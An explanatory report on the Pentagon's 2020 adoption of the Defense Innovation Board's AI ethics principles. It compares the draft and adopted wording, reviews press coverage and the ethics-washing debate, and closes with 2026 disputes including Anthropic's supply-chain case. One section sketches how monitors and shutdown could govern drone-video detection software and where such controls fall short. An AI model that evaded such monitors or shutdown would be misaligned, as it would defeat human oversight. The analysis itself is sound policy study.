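The Defense Innovation Board spent 15 months on the principles. It held two public listening sessions at universities and three roundtables, whose participants included AI researchers, human rights lawyers and retired generals, and it received almost 200 pages of public comments. It also tested the draft in a classified session against current intelligence about how AI might be used in war. The board's *AI Principles* came out in October 2019.

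The board wrote that it had designed the principles "neither to gloss over contentious issues nor restrict the Department's capabilities." The second half matters for the later criticism because it means the board never promised that the principles would forbid anything.

The Pentagon kept all five headings and rewrote the text under each. The adopted wording, which covers combat and non-combat uses, appears in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

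| Principle | What the Pentagon adopted | Main changes from the board's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Personnel use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | "Human beings" became "DoD personnel"; responsibility for "outcomes" disappeared |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias | "Avoid" became "minimize"; a reference to harming people disappeared |
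| Traceable | Relevant personnel understand the technology and how it was developed, and can audit its methods and data sources | "Technical experts" became "relevant personnel" |
| Reliable | Each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life | "Robustness" became "effectiveness" |
| Governable | Systems can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the department can shut down any that misbehave | The words "human or automated" disappeared from the shutdown requirement, as did "escalatory" |

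Some of the changes made the text firmer. Where the board had written that the Pentagon "should" do something, the Pentagon wrote that it "will." Shanahan, who was still running the JAIC, said lawyers had made most of the changes and kept "the spirit and intent" of the draft.

At least two of the changes seem to affect the substance of the principles, not just their legal wording. Without the word "outcomes," an officer could accept responsibility for using a system while denying responsibility for what it did. "Robustness" usually means a system keeps working when conditions change, which Maven's algorithms failed to do in the Philippines.

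The board also made twelve recommendations for applying the principles. It wanted the JAIC to sort the Pentagon's uses of AI by risk, so that mature, low-risk software could move quickly and everything else would get more scrutiny. It also asked for benchmarks that compare AI with human performance, which Maven's team had lacked. In its announcement, the Pentagon put the JAIC in charge of coordinating the work but didn't mention the risk ranking or the benchmarks.

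### What two of the principles would mean for drone video

To make box-drawing software like Maven's traceable, a team would have to record which footage it used for training, who labeled that footage, and how often each version made mistakes on each kind of object and terrain. The team would also need to log which version ran on each flight, since developers may revise the software within days, as Maven's did. The analyst watching the screen would need to know some of this too, for example that the training footage included very few trucks parked under trees.

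If a crew then struck the wrong truck, an investigator could find out which version had flagged it and whether anyone had tested that version on similar ground. Finding out why the network flagged that truck would be much harder, because people can't read reasons from the numbers inside a neural network. The board knew about this "black box" problem and recommended research on it. The principle is therefore more useful for getting people to document how they built a system than for explaining any single detection.

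To make the same software governable, the team would have to decide what counts as misbehavior and then build a way to detect it. A monitor could compare incoming video with the training footage and warn the analyst when the drone flies over snow for the first time. It could also count the boxes that analysts reject and shut the detector off when there are too many. But that count would leave out people the software missed, so someone would still have to check samples of video in which it had found nothing.

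Shutting down a program that only draws boxes on video does little harm, since the analysts can go back to watching plain video. Shutdown is a weaker safeguard when the software passes coordinates to a strike crew, because it doesn't recall the coordinates already sent.

A team could do all of this well and still supply targets for a strike that many people would consider wrong, because neither principle covers when the military may use the software to kill.

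### How reporters covered the announcement

Defense One, a trade site, reported the story six days early. Tucker (2020) reported in *Pentagon to Adopt Detailed Principles for Using AI* that the Pentagon would follow the board's draft closely, and quoted Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. That week Defense One also quoted Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, on how unclear international law is about increasingly autonomous weapons.

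Inside Defense and C4ISRNET covered the announcement for the defense trade on the day it was made. The C4ISRNET report also ran in Air Force Times as *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*. For a general audience, there were reports from two news agencies, Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) and AFP's *Pentagon adopts 'ethical principles' for artificial intelligence use* (2020), and from The Washington Times (2020). The technology site The Next Web followed a day later with *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020).

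| Report | What it led with | Whom it quoted | Outside critic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside Defense | The Pentagon accepting its advisers' proposals | Esper, Schmidt | No |
| Air Force Times | The military's new "broad principles" | Deasy, Shanahan, Schmidt | No |
| AFP | Persuading technology companies to work with the military | Esper, Shanahan | No |
| Associated Press | Plans to speed up AI on the battlefield | Shanahan, Crootof, Lucy Suchman | Yes |
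| The Washington Times | A "major step" toward firm controls | Esper, Shanahan, Schmidt, Crootof, Suchman | Yes |
| The Next Web | Guidelines too hazy to apply | Suchman | Yes |

The three reports that quoted a critic all quoted Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare. She spoke to the Associated Press, and the other two outlets credited the agency for her words, so the three reports are not independent examples of criticism. AFP, like the trade press, quoted no critic. The coverage is therefore weak evidence that the general press was more critical than the trade press.

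A report can also be critical without quoting critics. Air Force Times quoted none, but it compared the adopted text with the board's draft and warned that some of the changes "could be contentious." Its example was the principle on shutting systems down. It reported that the board had debated whether to require a way for humans to do this and had compromised on "human or automated." The Pentagon then removed those words.

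The deletion matters a little less than it first appears to, since an automatic cutoff would also have satisfied the board's version. Still, the adopted principle no longer mentions a human, and at least two accounts overstated the Pentagon's promise by including one. The Washington Times described a "blanket policy" under which a human monitor could override the AI at all times, and Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, took the principle to mean that human operators must be able to shut a system down.

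Shanahan argued in Air Force Times that "relevant personnel" in the traceable principle went further than the board's "technical experts" because it covers more people. It does cover more people, since it can include a commander or an analyst. But an "appropriate understanding" for a commander is probably shallower than one for an engineer, so the Pentagon may have weakened the requirement while extending it to more people.

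The trade press also covered the commercial side of the story. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Adopts New Ethical Principles For Artificial Intelligence* opened with officials' hopes that the guidelines would help them work with "non-traditional partners," which mostly means technology companies that don't usually sell to the military. Contractors reading this would have seen an opening for new competitors. AFP led with the same motive but described it more bluntly, as an attempt to convince the technology giants to collaborate, which its readers would have seen as a public relations problem.

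### Was it "ethics-washing"?

Suchman told the Associated Press that she feared the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project," an effort to look ethical without changing much. She objected to the word "appropriate," which she said was "open to a lot of interpretations." The Next Web wrote that the principles did not restrict how the military could use AI in war, and compared the governable principle to adding an off switch. Many arms control advocates wanted a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which the United States opposed.

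Shanahan replied that the principles were broad on purpose, because specific restrictions could become outdated and constrain the military. "Tech adapts. Tech evolves," he said. This is a reasonable argument against writing rules for particular kinds of software, since rules written in 2020 for object detectors would have been little help with the chatbots that came later. But it doesn't answer Suchman's objection. The phrase "appropriate levels of judgment" leaves unclear how much a person must do before the military acts on a machine's output, and the Pentagon could have specified that without naming any technology.

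Shanahan's own remarks are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted the principles to improve its reputation. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon Adopts New Ethical Principles for Using AI in War*, a longer version of the Associated Press story, he said the principles were helping to win back support from the technology industry. He also told reporters that if the Pentagon had had such principles when Maven began, and had been open about the project, "maybe we would have had a different outcome" with Google. That seems doubtful, because Google's protesters objected to taking any part in the business of war, all of which the principles allow.

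The principles were probably more than publicity, even if reputation was one motive, since developing them took fifteen months of hearings and a classified test. Shanahan had hired an ethicist for the JAIC, and he promised guidance on procurement, technical safeguards and training. According to Klare, Shanahan said that writing the principles "was the easy part" and that working out where to apply them was the hard part. In the Associated Press story, Crootof called the principles a good first step, but said the military still had to show that it could evaluate the data its AI systems used and the risk of those systems being hacked.

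The best test of the principles would be whether they ever changed a system. *Ethics for an Automated Army* describes one case, in which guidelines that the Pentagon later wrote for contractors helped a team realize that its software for reading x-rays could deny critical care to patients with certain rare conditions. The team therefore tested the software on rare kinds of images. This was an improvement, but to a medical program, and Suchman was worried about weapons.

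### What National Defense published

No *National Defense* report on the February announcement, by Harper or anyone else, can be confirmed. The magazine covered the ethics of military AI that autumn, first in a National Defense podcast (2020) on November 6 that also discussed laser weapons for fighter jets and a 500-ship Navy. Four days later, it published Harper's *Pentagon Grappling With AI's Ethical Challenges* (2020).

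Harper reported that the Pentagon had to work through "a plethora of ethical issues" while staying ahead of its adversaries. To show why this was urgent, he cited a DARPA contest that August in which an AI agent built by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5-0 in simulated dogfights.

Harper's sources included two analysts from outside the Pentagon. Peter W. Singer, of the think tank New America, said that AI raises two kinds of questions the military had never faced: what a machine may do on its own, and who takes responsibility for what it does. The Pentagon had made the second question harder to answer in February, when it dropped "outcomes" from the board's draft. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, thought the Pentagon was right to give AI more attention than it gives most new weapons technology.

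The article also quoted Kevin Fahey, a senior acquisition official, who said of proving such systems safe, "We struggled with it policy-wise as much as anything." He was speaking at a conference held by NDIA, which owns the magazine. This was a good use of the trade press's access to officials, since Fahey was admitting to a difficulty. The article also drew on a wider range of sources than the magazine's January 2018 article on Maven, which relied on Shanahan and people from industry.

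The magazine covered the principles most directly in December, in an article by Seckler rather than Harper. *AI Ethical Principles Offer Strength, Opportunity* (Seckler, 2020) opened with Brian Schimpf, chief executive of the defense technology company Anduril, who said the Pentagon had to adopt AI's best practices if the United States wanted to remain a superpower. It then discussed what the principles would mean for military operations, industry and acquisition. Suppliers needed that information, but opening with one of them makes the principles look at first like a business opportunity rather than a constraint.

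### The principles in 2026

The principles apparently still apply, although the Pentagon has turned against the "equitable" one. A Department of Defense instruction on AI in public affairs, issued in 2025 or later, repeats the "responsible" principle and cites Esper's memo. But in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced, "Gone are the days of equitable AI," according to techdatorom's *Hegseth Vows to Purge Woke Influences From Military AI Development* (2026). Defense One (2026) reported that his new strategy required AI contracts to allow "any lawful use." Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, rejected that term because the company prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk in March,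 an appeals court upheld the decision 2-1 in September, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The 2020 principles would not have settled the dispute, because they prohibit neither use and leave the Pentagon to decide how much human judgment is appropriate.
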